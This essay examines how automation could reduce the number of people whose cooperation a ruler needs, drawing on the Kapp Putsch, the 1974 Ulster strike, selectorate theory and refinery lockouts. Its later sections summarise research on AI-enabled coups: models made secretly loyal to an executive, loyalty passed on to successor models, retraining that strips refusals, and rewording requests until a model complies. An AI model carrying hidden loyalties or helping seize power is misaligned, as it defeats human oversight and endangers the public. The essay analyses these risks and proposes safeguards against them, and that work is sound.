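The lowest possible minimum crew is zero. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI at this point self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died suddenly, the AI systems would go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term that people define in many ways.

For this, robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, and eventually replace them. To grow, the AI systems would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings. In the long run, they would need to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as a geomagnetic storm. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that being able to do the work would not be enough. If AI could run a power station but people still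 did the work, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the electricity failed.

She also expects a period when nobody knows whether AI is self-sufficient, because people would still do odd jobs and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace. The calculation above has the same problem, because it can't distinguish 50 people whom robots could replace in a week from 50 whose absence would eventually stop everything.

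In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

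Binder's growth model, which assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work, gives a faster build-out, with robot production rising from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. There is some historical support for both the faster and slower estimates. Denain and Rivière found that annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, but that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

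Cotra also thinks very capable AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would avoid most of Lee's objections. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop. Nobody can use the staffing of today's refineries and ports to estimate how many people such an economy would need.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

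An industry could manage without people, badly, long before it would be sensible to remove them. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks the stages by asking what would happen to output if everyone in an industry stopped working:

- Adequacy is the first point at which output would not fall to zero. Farming has never reached it. Tractors and harvesters add enormously to what farmers produce, but without people they would stand in the fields.
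- Parity is the point at which losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left, because dealing with them costs more than they contribute. Chess is already like this. A person can help a chess program only by agreeing with it.

An industry that has just reached adequacy has a minimum crew of zero if very little output is enough, but it might need hundreds of thousands of people to keep producing at its usual rate. Parity doesn't mean that people are dispensable either. An industry would be past parity, for example, if removing the AI cut its output by 90 percent and removing the people cut it by 40 percent.

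Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes mines, chip factories and power stations. She wrote that AI research was probably not yet at adequacy, because teams of AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked if it was. Nobody would notice when AI research reached adequacy, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. In August 2026, Claude still did none of Anthropic's research entirely alone. That fits her view but doesn't show what would happen if the people left.

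Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median date for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. Its own dates are early 2031 and late 2034. The production dates are not quite comparable, because the later one also covers everything needed to win a war. Cotra expects research supremacy within a year of research parity, as AI systems equivalent to millions of researchers speed up further progress. Production would follow as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough machines for it to operate.

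Lee gave no dates for these stages, but he would presumably put production parity much later than 2032. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. Production could then reach parity, because losing the machines would be a disaster, but remain short of adequacy for decades, because nothing would work without the people who do the rest. Cotra describes adequacy as coming before parity, but if Lee is right, production could reach parity first.

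### Needed and employed

The number of people with jobs may stay far above any of these minimums. The United States has about 46 times as many workers as the second case's crew of 3.7 million. Health care and social assistance employed 24 million people in October 2026, and hotels, restaurants and entertainment employed another 17 million. Power stations could keep running for a month without most of this work, although people would suffer badly without hospitals.

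Official forecasts show this kind of work growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports a projected gain of 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides because the population is ageing. That gain is 11 times the whole crew in the case with capable robots. The Bureau also projects that services for elderly and disabled people will add 625,400 jobs, more than any other detailed industry. These forecasts extend past trends and could prove badly wrong if robots learned to care for people.

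Some customers will probably pay for a person even when a machine could do the job. Binder mentions babysitting and singing as work that people may want to keep for humans. Child care services employ 1.1 million Americans, more than the control rooms and guard posts of all ten industries combined.

Laws can also keep people in jobs that machines could do, as American rules on reactor operators and armed guards already do. Binder thinks regulation will slow automation but not stop it, because production would move to a state or country with looser rules. That is plausible for factories but less so for water treatment, local power lines and ports, which have to be near their customers. A government could therefore require human crews there for as long as it was willing to pay for them.

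Employment in the essential industries could rise even as the number of people they need falls. Binder expects capable AI to set off a rush to build robots, chips and automated factories, which could draw more people into manufacturing while the boom lasted. Many of them would be building the machines that later reduced the number of workers needed. During those years, a country's employment figures would be a very poor guide to how many workers its economy could not run without.

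## Coups: whose cooperation a ruler still needs

If an economy needs fewer people, a new ruler has fewer to win over, and fewer can bring him down by refusing to work. In March 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch tried to overthrow the German government. They took Berlin without a fight but gave up within days because so many people refused to work for them.

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, so the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the disbanding of the Ehrhardt Brigade, a volunteer unit left over from the fighting after the First World War. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the brigade to Berlin instead. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider 2021) recounts how Noske called the army's commanders together in the middle of the night and learned that the troops in the city would not protect the government. The ministers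 fled, and on the morning of 13 March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers occupied the government district. Wolfgang Kapp, who ran an agricultural credit institution in East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike. Twelve million people joined it, or 2,400 for every soldier in the brigade. Trains and trams stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin's electricity, gas and water failed, according to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, and when they refused he threatened strike leaders with summary execution. Soldiers fired on strikers in several places, but the strike went on.

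Many officials refused as well. The central bank would not pay the soldiers' wages. Brecht (1966), then a senior official in the Chancellery, recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)* that he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the 1918 revolutionaries' decrees had looked without an official stamp. When a man arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp, Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer and left with the stamps.

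Brecht blamed the collapse equally on the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top ministry officials. He was one of those officials, so he may have overrated their part, and it is hard to say whether the strike alone would have been enough. But many officials in eastern Germany sided with Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 district administrators for being willing to follow him.

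If software had run the trains, the power stations and the central bank's payments, a strike would have stopped much less. Kapp would have needed the cooperation of the people who controlled the software. Whether a few hundred people are easier to win over than 12 million strikers depends on what a ruler can offer them and how easily he can replace them.

### The price of a supporter

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses two numbers to explain much of what rulers do. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of the party in a one-party state. W is the size of the winning coalition, which is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can spend resources, R, on public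 goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for the coalition, which can't exceed R/W per supporter. Leaders keep whatever they don't spend.

In their example, a leader has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. With a coalition of ten, the leader can instead give each supporter $100, which they prefer. With a coalition of 100, each supporter would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. A leader who needs few supporters therefore has less reason to spend on things like courts or clean water.

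Suppose a government has $10 billion a year to spend as it likes. If the ruler needs 100,000 officers, officials, managers and engineers, each can get at most $100,000. If automation cuts the number to 500, each can get up to $20 million.

Rulers can usually pay supporters far less than the maximum, because changing sides is risky. A challenger may promise a supporter a fortune to defect, then choose other people once in power. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place in the new coalition is W/S. If S is one million, that chance is 10 percent when W is 100,000 and 0.05 percent when W is 500.

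A simplified version, which leaves out public goods, shows what this is worth to the ruler. Let g be the yearly payment to each supporter and δ the value that a supporter puts on a dollar next year, compared with a dollar now. Staying loyal is worth g / (1 − δ) in total. A challenger can offer at most R/W in the first year, and after that the defector gets g a year with probability W/S and otherwise nothing. Supporters stay loyal if

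g ≥ (R/W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ at 0.9, the results are:

| W | S | Maximum per supporter | Payment that keeps them loyal | Share the ruler can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $11,000 | 89% |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | $20 million | $2 million | 90% |
| 500 | 600 | $20 million | $8 million | 60% |

Shrinking the coalition from 100,000 people to 500 hardly changes what the ruler pays in total, although each supporter gets about 180 times as much. The number of possible replacements matters much more. In the theory, S is the number of people with a say in choosing the leader. For a crew of operators, the comparable number is how many people could do their jobs. If only 600 people in the country could do the work of the 500, almost any defector would keep a job under the next ruler, so the current ruler has to pay four times as much.

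A ruler who wants to pay operators less for their loyalty has a reason to train many more of them than are needed to run the machines. Using AI to speed up training would help. The operators would gain if fewer people were trained, and might try to keep their knowledge to themselves.

The logic of selectorate theory is stronger than the evidence for it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory in a 2003 book with data from many countries, and reported that coalition size explained most of the effects usually credited to democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) reanalysed the same data and found that the book had controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not predict, so any effect that coalition size shared with democracy was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself and for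 income, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending, the opposite of the theory's prediction, and most of the other important findings disappeared.

The book built its measure of W partly from the components of a democracy score, so the data were unlikely to separate W from democracy well. The data also include no country that depended on just 500 people to keep its machines running. The table is useful for thinking about who has leverage over whom, but not for forecasting.

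### Guards who stand aside

People strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove the ruler, and money can't change that. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the usual account of it is too simple. Officers who overthrow a government also have to defeat whatever enemy it was facing, so a serious outside threat tends to keep an army loyal. The same should hold for operators, since a crew that deposed its ruler in wartime would have to fight the war as well as keep the electricity running.

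Armed forces can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) argues that dictators have to fear an army that declines to put down an uprising as well as one that stages a coup. Germany's elected government was failed in this way in 1920. Most of the generals who met Defence Minister Noske on the night of the coup advised against fighting the plotters, on the grounds that the German army does not shoot at the German army, though they did not offer to join them. The generals' refusal to fight drove the elected ministers out of Berlin, and further refusals to cooperate then made it impossible for Kapp, the coup's leader, to replace them.

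Operators can withhold cooperation even more easily than soldiers can, for example by being slow to restart a substation. But guards made up half the crew in the American estimate that assumed capable robots, so a ruler there might worry more about them than about the operators. If machines replaced the guards, the ruler would face the same dilemma with whoever controlled the machines.

### Three ways AI could help a small group

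*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if a ruler needed neither the guards nor the officials. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

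One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, which could come about without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will obey an illegal order in some situations. Forethought does not expect slavishly loyal AI by default, since many people would insist on legal limits. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which makes a demand for obedience sound reasonable.

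Open loyalty is the danger that depends most on a small human crew, because it replaces people who might have refused to cooperate with machines that won't. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, though. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. If the soldiers were still human, loyal AI in the ministries couldn't seize the capital for a ruler, but it could help him watch opponents and prosecute them selectively.

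AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought imagines a chief executive who replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which eventually control weapons. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception crude, easy to discover and a lot of work to produce.

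If a country's army relied on an AI company's models, the company's chief executive could try to use them to seize power. Only the company would need to run with few people for this plan to work, so the country could be at risk even if it still had millions of operators and officials elsewhere. AI research still needs people, so the chief executive would have to recruit or deceive some of the staff.

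The remaining danger is that a few people could have sole access to the best AI. They might use it to hack military robots, if the army uses them, or to build weapons secretly in factories without workers who might talk. They might also use it to take power by ordinary political means, with better propaganda, better legal advice and a better sense of which allies to approach. This last route doesn't depend on reducing the number of operators, and politicians in some countries have ended democracy without AI.

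Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising and companies will keep dangerous models to themselves. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Two months is a short lead by historical standards, but the same lead would matter more if AI were improving several times as fast.

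### Adding people back

Many of the safeguards Forethought proposes are meant to increase the number of people a plotter needs. Forethought suggests that no one person should command enough military robots for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group, as they do now with soldiers, or orders to a large group could need approval from several senior people. If a plot needs 2,000 robots and each officer controls 100, the plotter has to win over 20 officers instead of giving one command.

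Forethought also wants armies to buy from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI couldn't spread to every weapon. It wants a shutdown switch on autonomous weapons that works separately from the AI and, more tentatively, a rule that such weapons never fire on a country's own citizens.

Inside AI companies, different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of them. Several people would review the code, and outside auditors with access to each model's internal workings and training data would search it for hidden aims. After training, staff would also take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anybody alters them, and store it in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that somebody put in during training, which the audits would still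 have to catch.

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought advises companies to tell auditors, legislators and many of their own employees what their models can do, and to share most of those abilities widely. It makes exceptions for weapons design, which several government bodies should oversee, and for hacking abilities, which should go first to the people who defend critical systems. It also advises governments not to merge all frontier AI development into one national project unless they have to.

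Forethought admits that these measures could slow research, and that a leader will find it easier to argue for dropping a safeguard that hinders everyone's work. The measures would also bring back some of the jobs that automation had just removed, and an army or company under pressure to save money might not want to pay for them.

### Leaders, crews and outsiders

Defences against a leader who misuses the crew may not help against a crew that rebels, or against outsiders who capture its members.

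A leader already has the right to give the crew orders, so the early steps of a takeover can look like normal work. The main protection is a crew whose members know the law and can refuse illegal orders without losing their jobs.

The crew itself would have a clear financial motive to seize power. In the example with 500 supporters and a million possible replacements, each supporter gets $2 million a year and the ruler keeps $9 billion. If the supporters removed him and split the money equally, each would get $20 million. But they would have to trust each other, even though any 400 who could run the machines would gain by excluding the other 100. They would also need the guards' support.

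The group that seizes power could be a company. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that AI companies could control so much of the world's economy that they could "launch the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access. He presents this as part of an extreme scenario, not a likely one. It assumes that a country couldn't switch to another supplier or run its own model.

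A small crew would be cheaper for outsiders to bribe. Bribing 100,000 people with $1 million each would cost $100 billion, while bribing 500 would cost $500 million, which many governments could afford. If 20 of the 500 had all the access the outsiders needed, the bribes would cost $20 million. Taking the crew's families hostage, as the Northern Bank thieves did, would also be practical, whereas Kapp's soldiers could not have held the families of 12 million strikers.

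Some defences against outsiders or a rebellious crew can make it easier for a leader to abuse power. Keeping the crew's names secret makes its members harder for outsiders to find, but also hides them from journalists and courts that might otherwise learn what the leader was asking them to do. A large reserve of trained replacements weakens a rebellious crew, but also lets a leader dismiss anyone who refuses an order. A country could train the reserve and still reduce this risk by requiring a court or the legislature to approve dismissals.

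### How many people can keep a secret

A plotter usually needs secrecy as well as cooperation, and small numbers help with that too. If n people know about a plot and each independently has a probability q of exposing it, the plot stays hidden with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each person's chance of exposing the plot, q, is 5 percent, the chance of keeping it secret is 77 percent with five people, 36 percent with the 20 officers in the robot army, and 8 percent with 50 people. If q is only 1 percent, 50 people keep the secret 61 percent of the time, though 500 would almost certainly fail.

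The n in this formula is the number of people who understand that they are part of a plot. This may be much smaller than the crew, because a leader can divide the plot into tasks that look ordinary. AI could make this easier by doing the tasks that would raise suspicion.

People's decisions to talk are not independent either. Suppose that in half of all crews nobody would ever expose a plot, perhaps because the leader picked every member for loyalty, and in the other half each member has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The average chance is still 5 percent, but a plot known to 50 people now stays hidden about 50 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if each person independently had a 5 percent chance of talking.

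In 2016 the physicist David Grimes tried to estimate the real rate of exposure from three conspiracies that had come to light, including the NSA's mass surveillance. His estimate most favourable to the conspirators was about a four in a million chance of exposure per person per year. At that rate, 50 people would have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes involving hundreds of thousands of people would soon fail, but the same figure implies that a small group would hardly ever be caught.

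Critics pointed out that he had used only conspiracies that failed, which makes exposure look more likely than it is. He also counted very large groups as conspirators, including some 30,000 people at the NSA, although many of them may have known nothing about the programme. That makes each person who did know look less likely to talk. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger, so neither his rate nor the invented 5 percent is a good basis for a forecast. Comparing a small group with a large one is safer, because the comparison holds for any rate.

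A coup doesn't always need secrecy, and the one in Berlin didn't. Rumours of a coup were circulating in early March 1920, and the government knew hours in advance that the brigade was coming. The plotters took the city because nobody would stop them, and no whistleblower could have changed that. A plot that a few machines could carry out in minutes would leave even less time to act on a warning.

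### Machines that refuse

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher 2025), a short book about government in an automated society, calls human refusal an "implicit" guardrail. Nobody designed it, but companies and governments avoid many illegal acts because an employee might refuse to take part or might tell the public. Fisher adds that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. That may be too hopeful. When onlookers booed the Ehrhardt Brigade as it marched out of Berlin, the soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd and killed 12 people.

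AI that replaced soldiers and officials might refuse to take part in a coup, as they could have. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less specific about coups, but its 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

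Copies of one AI model tend to make the same choice about whether to refuse an order, while officials may choose differently. Suppose an order has to pass through 50 officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.5 percent. If copies of one model hold the 50 posts, always make the same choice, and have the same 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all comply is 90 percent. The model would have to refuse 99.5 percent of the time to be as good a barrier as the officials. This calculation overstates how strong a barrier the officials are, because a ruler can often replace an official who refuses.

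A reliable model could refuse a blatant order 99.5 percent of the time. But a plotter can reword a request as often as necessary. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 39 percent. A general who sounded out 100 officers would probably be arrested before he had asked them all. Failed attempts to enlist an AI therefore need to carry a risk too. Forethought proposes that companies log use of their models and configure the models to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

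Deciding what the machine should refuse is also difficult. In 1920, when Kapp tried to take power, Brecht knew who the lawful chancellor was and had sworn an oath to the constitution. He wrote that officials faced a much harder choice twelve years later, when the constitutional president himself appointed the new chancellors, Papen and then Hitler. Most ministry officials, he wrote, supported the president in both periods. A machine that simply followed the law would probably have refused to work for Kapp, but it might well have worked for Hitler in January 1933.

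Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider not only legality but also whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power stays accountable and whether the person is acting openly. But the answers depend on information that a plotter may control. Forethought adds that armies may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is lawful when a commander insists that it is. A government that did trust it would give the model's developer some influence over which orders the army obeys.

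### Changing the rules

Kapp had no quick way to change what Brecht was willing to do, but whoever trains a model can change what it refuses. According to Forethought, AI company employees in 2025 already had access to versions of models with few safeguards, and technical staff often retrained models during their research. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain a model if its developer has published the weights.

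A model's refusal is therefore a better defence against customers than against developers. A president who rents a model from a company has to get the model to comply or persuade the company to help. The head of the company may only have to persuade the people who can authorise retraining the model to comply. If two people must sign off, their willingness to refuse has to provide some of the protection that thousands of officials provided in 1920.

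Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but it gives reasons to build them anyway. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and other powerful people will resist losing their own share of control. Many potential usurpers would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards. These arguments are strongest where the AI company and the government are independent and somewhat suspicious of each other. They are much weaker if a head of state has nationalised the company, or if the company's chief executive has the government's support.

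### Force and legitimacy

Controlling the economy would not be enough to control a country. Kapp had soldiers but no working economy. A crew of 500 operators who tried to seize power would have the opposite problem. They could shut off the electricity, but the police could arrest them, and the public would blame them for the blackout. They could hold out only if nobody else could restart the system before the government gave in, or if enough of the guards took their side. An AI company with no army would be in much the same position unless it could build or hack weapons, which is why those two steps matter so much in Forethought's scenarios.

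Rulers also do better when people believe they have a right to rule. The strike of 1920 united groups that agreed on little else, including Communists who hated the elected government but joined in to save it. In 1933 the labour movement gave in to Hitler without a fight. Schneider attributes this to mass unemployment, the split between Social Democrats and Communists, weakened unions and probably resignation to an opponent who seemed overwhelming. Workers still ran Germany's trains and power stations in 1933, so they had much of the same power to stop the country, but a general strike against a lawfully appointed chancellor with a mass following was no longer realistic.

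Selectorate theory treats support mainly as something a ruler buys, so it leaves little room for whether people accept his rule. If they do, he may never find out how many of them he needs. A ruler without that acceptance can try to make resistance look pointless, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. Kapp had trouble even announcing that he had won, because the printers and telephone operators were on strike. A plotter with persuasive AI and a working network could tell every official in the country, before they started work, that all their colleagues had already agreed to cooperate.

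## Strikes and refusals by a small crew

Twelve million strikers helped defeat Kapp's coup in Germany in 1920. In Northern Ireland in 1974, a strike that began with little support outside the power stations brought down the government in two weeks. People who run essential machines can have influence far out of proportion to their numbers, as long as nobody else can run the machines.

### Positional power

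Sociologists call this kind of influence positional power. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure it in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), and Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989) applied the idea to the United States in *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977*. Positional power differs from skill, as Moody (2023) shows in *In Search of Worker Strategy* with an example from the historian John Womack. The janitors in an office tower need little training, but the building soon becomes unusable without them.

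Perrone used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how far a stoppage in one industry would spread. According to Moody, Perrone found that workers in industries where a stoppage would spread far earned somewhat higher wages but were hardly more likely to strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to win the higher wages.

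A group's leverage depends on how much output stops when it stops work, and on how long it takes to replace. A simple measure is

leverage per striker = (output lost per day × days to replace the strikers) / number of strikers.

Suppose 500 people run a refinery that makes 100,000 barrels a day, and the company would need 30 days to find and train replacements. A strike could reduce output by up to 3 million barrels, or 6,000 per striker. If automation cuts the crew to 50 and replacing them still takes 30 days, the potential loss per striker rises to 60,000 barrels. If the company then trains a reserve crew that can take over in three days, it falls back to 6,000.

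Cutting the crew from 500 to 50 does not by itself change the company's total loss from a strike, so the smaller crew can't extract more overall. But each member could ask for ten times as much, and 50 people can agree to strike more easily than 500.

The formula leaves out stockpiles, which can delay the effect of a strike for weeks. It also treats all output alike, although a day without drinking water does more harm than a day without petrol.

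### Ulster, May 1974

From January 1974, Northern Ireland had an Executive in which unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Under the Sunningdale Agreement, a new Council of Ireland would also give the Irish Republic a say in the region's affairs. Many Protestants objected, and the Ulster Workers' Council threatened a general strike. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes the Workers' Council as a very small, informal committee with almost no organisation outside the power stations.

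The Ulster Workers' Council called the strike on 14 May 1974, after Northern Ireland's Assembly voted 44 to 28 to support the Executive's policy. Most people went to work the next morning. At the Belfast shipyard, only 50 to 100 of the 10,000 workers voted for the strike at first, according to *Belfast on Strike* (Miller, 1974).

The power workers had a much bigger effect. The region normally used about 725 megawatts, and a loyalist politician told the Assembly that the workers would start by cutting this to about 400. By lunchtime on the first day, supply had fallen to 60 percent of normal. By 20 May it had fallen to about a third, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. Factories without electricity sent people home, whether or not they supported the strike.

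Most of the electricity came from one power station, Ballylumford. *Paisley* (Moloney and Pollak, 1986) reports that the station's 450 workers generated two-thirds of the region's supply in 1977. If the figures were similar in 1974, each worker generated the electricity for about 2,200 of the region's 1.5 million people.

The government had thousands of soldiers in Northern Ireland but could not easily replace these 450 workers. On the fourth day, ministers learned that the army could not run the power stations on its own. About 40 percent of the staff at another station, Coolkeeragh, were still turning up, most of them Catholics. But the minister of commerce, John Hume, had heard that Ballylumford would close completely if he let them work, according to Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, which draws on official papers.

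On 27 May the army took over 21 petrol stations. In response, the strike leaders called on people to stop helping with essential services and announced that the Ballylumford power station would shut at midnight. A total blackout would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant, according to Time's *NORTHERN IRELAND*. Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, resigned the next day, and the Executive collapsed.

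The power workers had help from the Ulster Defence Association, a Protestant paramilitary group with about 6,000 members, which blocked roads and threatened people who went to work. About 200 of its men, masked and carrying clubs and guns, marched into one engineering factory and ordered everyone out. Anderson concludes that people who stayed at home because they had no electricity or were afraid were victims of a lock-out, not strikers. Miller thought that calling it a "lock-out" understated how many Protestants came to support the strike once it seemed to be working. Melaugh also blames the British government's shambolic response. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, made matters worse with a broadcast that referred to "spongers", which many Protestants took as an insult to all of them.

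Paramilitaries also controlled the port of Larne, which gave them control of the approach to the biggest power station. Anderson points out that this let them reduce the electricity supply without consulting the power workers' leader. Anyone who controls access to a plant can therefore take over the leverage of its small crew.

### The same workers, three years later

In May 1977 the Protestant politician Ian Paisley and several of the groups behind the 1974 strike called another, this time demanding a tougher policy against the IRA and a return to majority rule. Billy Kelly, who had led the power workers in 1974, promised to cut electricity output to 30 percent of normal within three days, although he had hardly consulted anyone at Ballylumford.

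The Ballylumford workers voted by nearly three to two against joining the 1977 strike. Lynn and Melaugh report in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* that the paramilitaries again put up road blocks and that the police received 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days. With electricity available, many factories stayed open, and the organisers gave up after less than two weeks.

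Comparing the 1977 strike with that of 1974 is close to a controlled experiment, but other things had changed too. Lynn points out in a separate assessment of the 1977 strike that the largest unionist party and the Orange Order, a Protestant fraternal organisation, both opposed it. The government was better prepared and flew in 1,200 extra soldiers. Phoenix reports in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* that an army officer had recommended seizing oil refineries and other key installations at dawn on the third day. Officials thought the strike failed mainly because it had no single clear aim, and added that people were more afraid of losing their jobs than in 1974.

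The power workers gained something without striking. Their delegation met Roy Mason, the British minister for Northern Ireland, who signed a statement promising more police and soldiers. He had been working on the plan before the strike, so they may have gained little beyond the signature. Still, this fits Perrone's finding that positional power is more closely related to what people get than to how often they strike.

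When Paisley went to Ballylumford to change the workers' minds, they told him they would supply full power or none. If intimidation forced them out, they would all leave together, and hospitals and old people's homes would lose their electricity too. Paisley backed down, though the paramilitaries said later that they would have called the workers' bluff. In 1974 the strikers had been able to deprive factories of electricity while sparing most essential services. Operators who can choose whom to cut off have more leverage than those who can only turn everything off, because their threat is much easier to carry out.

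### When managers run the plant

During labor disputes, oil companies have often kept refineries running without their usual operators. These disputes are natural experiments in how few people a refinery needs, although few were well documented.

At Shell's Wood River refinery in Illinois, 2,100 operating and maintenance workers went on strike in August 1962 and stopped production completely for two months. Supervisors then got the plant partly running again, and the strikers returned in February 1963, after more than five months, according to the Madison County Historical Society's *The Sixties*. If the supervisors managed half the normal output, which is a guess, Shell lost roughly 110 days of normal production. Shell laid off 300 of the strikers, or one in seven, presumably because it had decided it didn't need them.

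Shell cut the workforce at its Deer Park complex in Texas from 3,000 to 1,500 between 1958 and 1963. Management still thought the industry had too many workers, and an eleven-month strike that began in 1962 did not change its mind, according to Texas Monthly's *Labor Pains*.

Later strikes followed a similar pattern. In the national oil strike of 1980, most of the 100 companies involved said that supervisors could run their equipment, but three refineries had to shut down, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2015). Managers kept three Mobil refineries running when almost 2,000 workers walked out in 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike*. Before a possible strike in 1996, Oil & Gas Journal expected some refiners to reduce output if non-union staff took over (*U.S. refinery strikes likely as OCAW, industry contract impasse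 continues*, 1996).

The Co-op Refinery in Regina, Canada, which can process 135,000 barrels of oil a day, locked out its workers in December 2019 in a dispute over pensions. The company had first built a camp on the site for replacements, Reuters (2019) reported. It had also hired more managers and put helicopters on standby, according to The Law of Work, a Canadian legal site. Reuters put the number locked out at 800, and The Law of Work at about 750. The union, Unifor, counts 689 members in *Voices from the Picket Line* and says the lockout lasted 201 days.

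The refinery kept running with managers and replacement workers. Socialist Alternative's *Regina Co-op Lockout of Workers*, a campaigning source, gives the only estimate of their number, which is less than half the usual workforce. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that half the posts were unnecessary, because a smaller crew can work longer hours. At 40 hours a week, 750 people work a total of 30,000 hours. At 84 hours a week, which some operators worked before the Texas City explosion, 375 people would work 31,500.

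*Locked Out Workers Block Entrances to Canada's Co-op Refinery* (Inspectioneering, 2020) reports that hundreds of union activists surrounded the refinery in January 2020 and stopped people and trucks from getting through. A helicopter can bring in a shift crew but can't carry out 135,000 barrels of fuel a day. As at Larne, the people at the gate had leverage that the company could not remove by replacing its operators.

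On 22 May 2020, oil from the Co-op Refinery got into the city's sewers. In *Co-op Refinery spill highlights dangers of relying on scab workers*, the union Unifor blamed inexperienced replacements and rejected the company's explanation, which involved windy weather. One spill isn't enough to show whether the smaller crew was less safe, since refineries also have spills with their regular staff.

ExxonMobil ran its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, for even longer without its usual workers. It locked out about 650 of them in May 2021, and they did not return until March 2022. Managers and temporary workers operated the plant, which could process about 369,000 barrels a day.

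### The air traffic controllers of 1981

Air traffic controllers looked much harder to replace. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return to work. He dismissed the roughly 11,350 who did not return.

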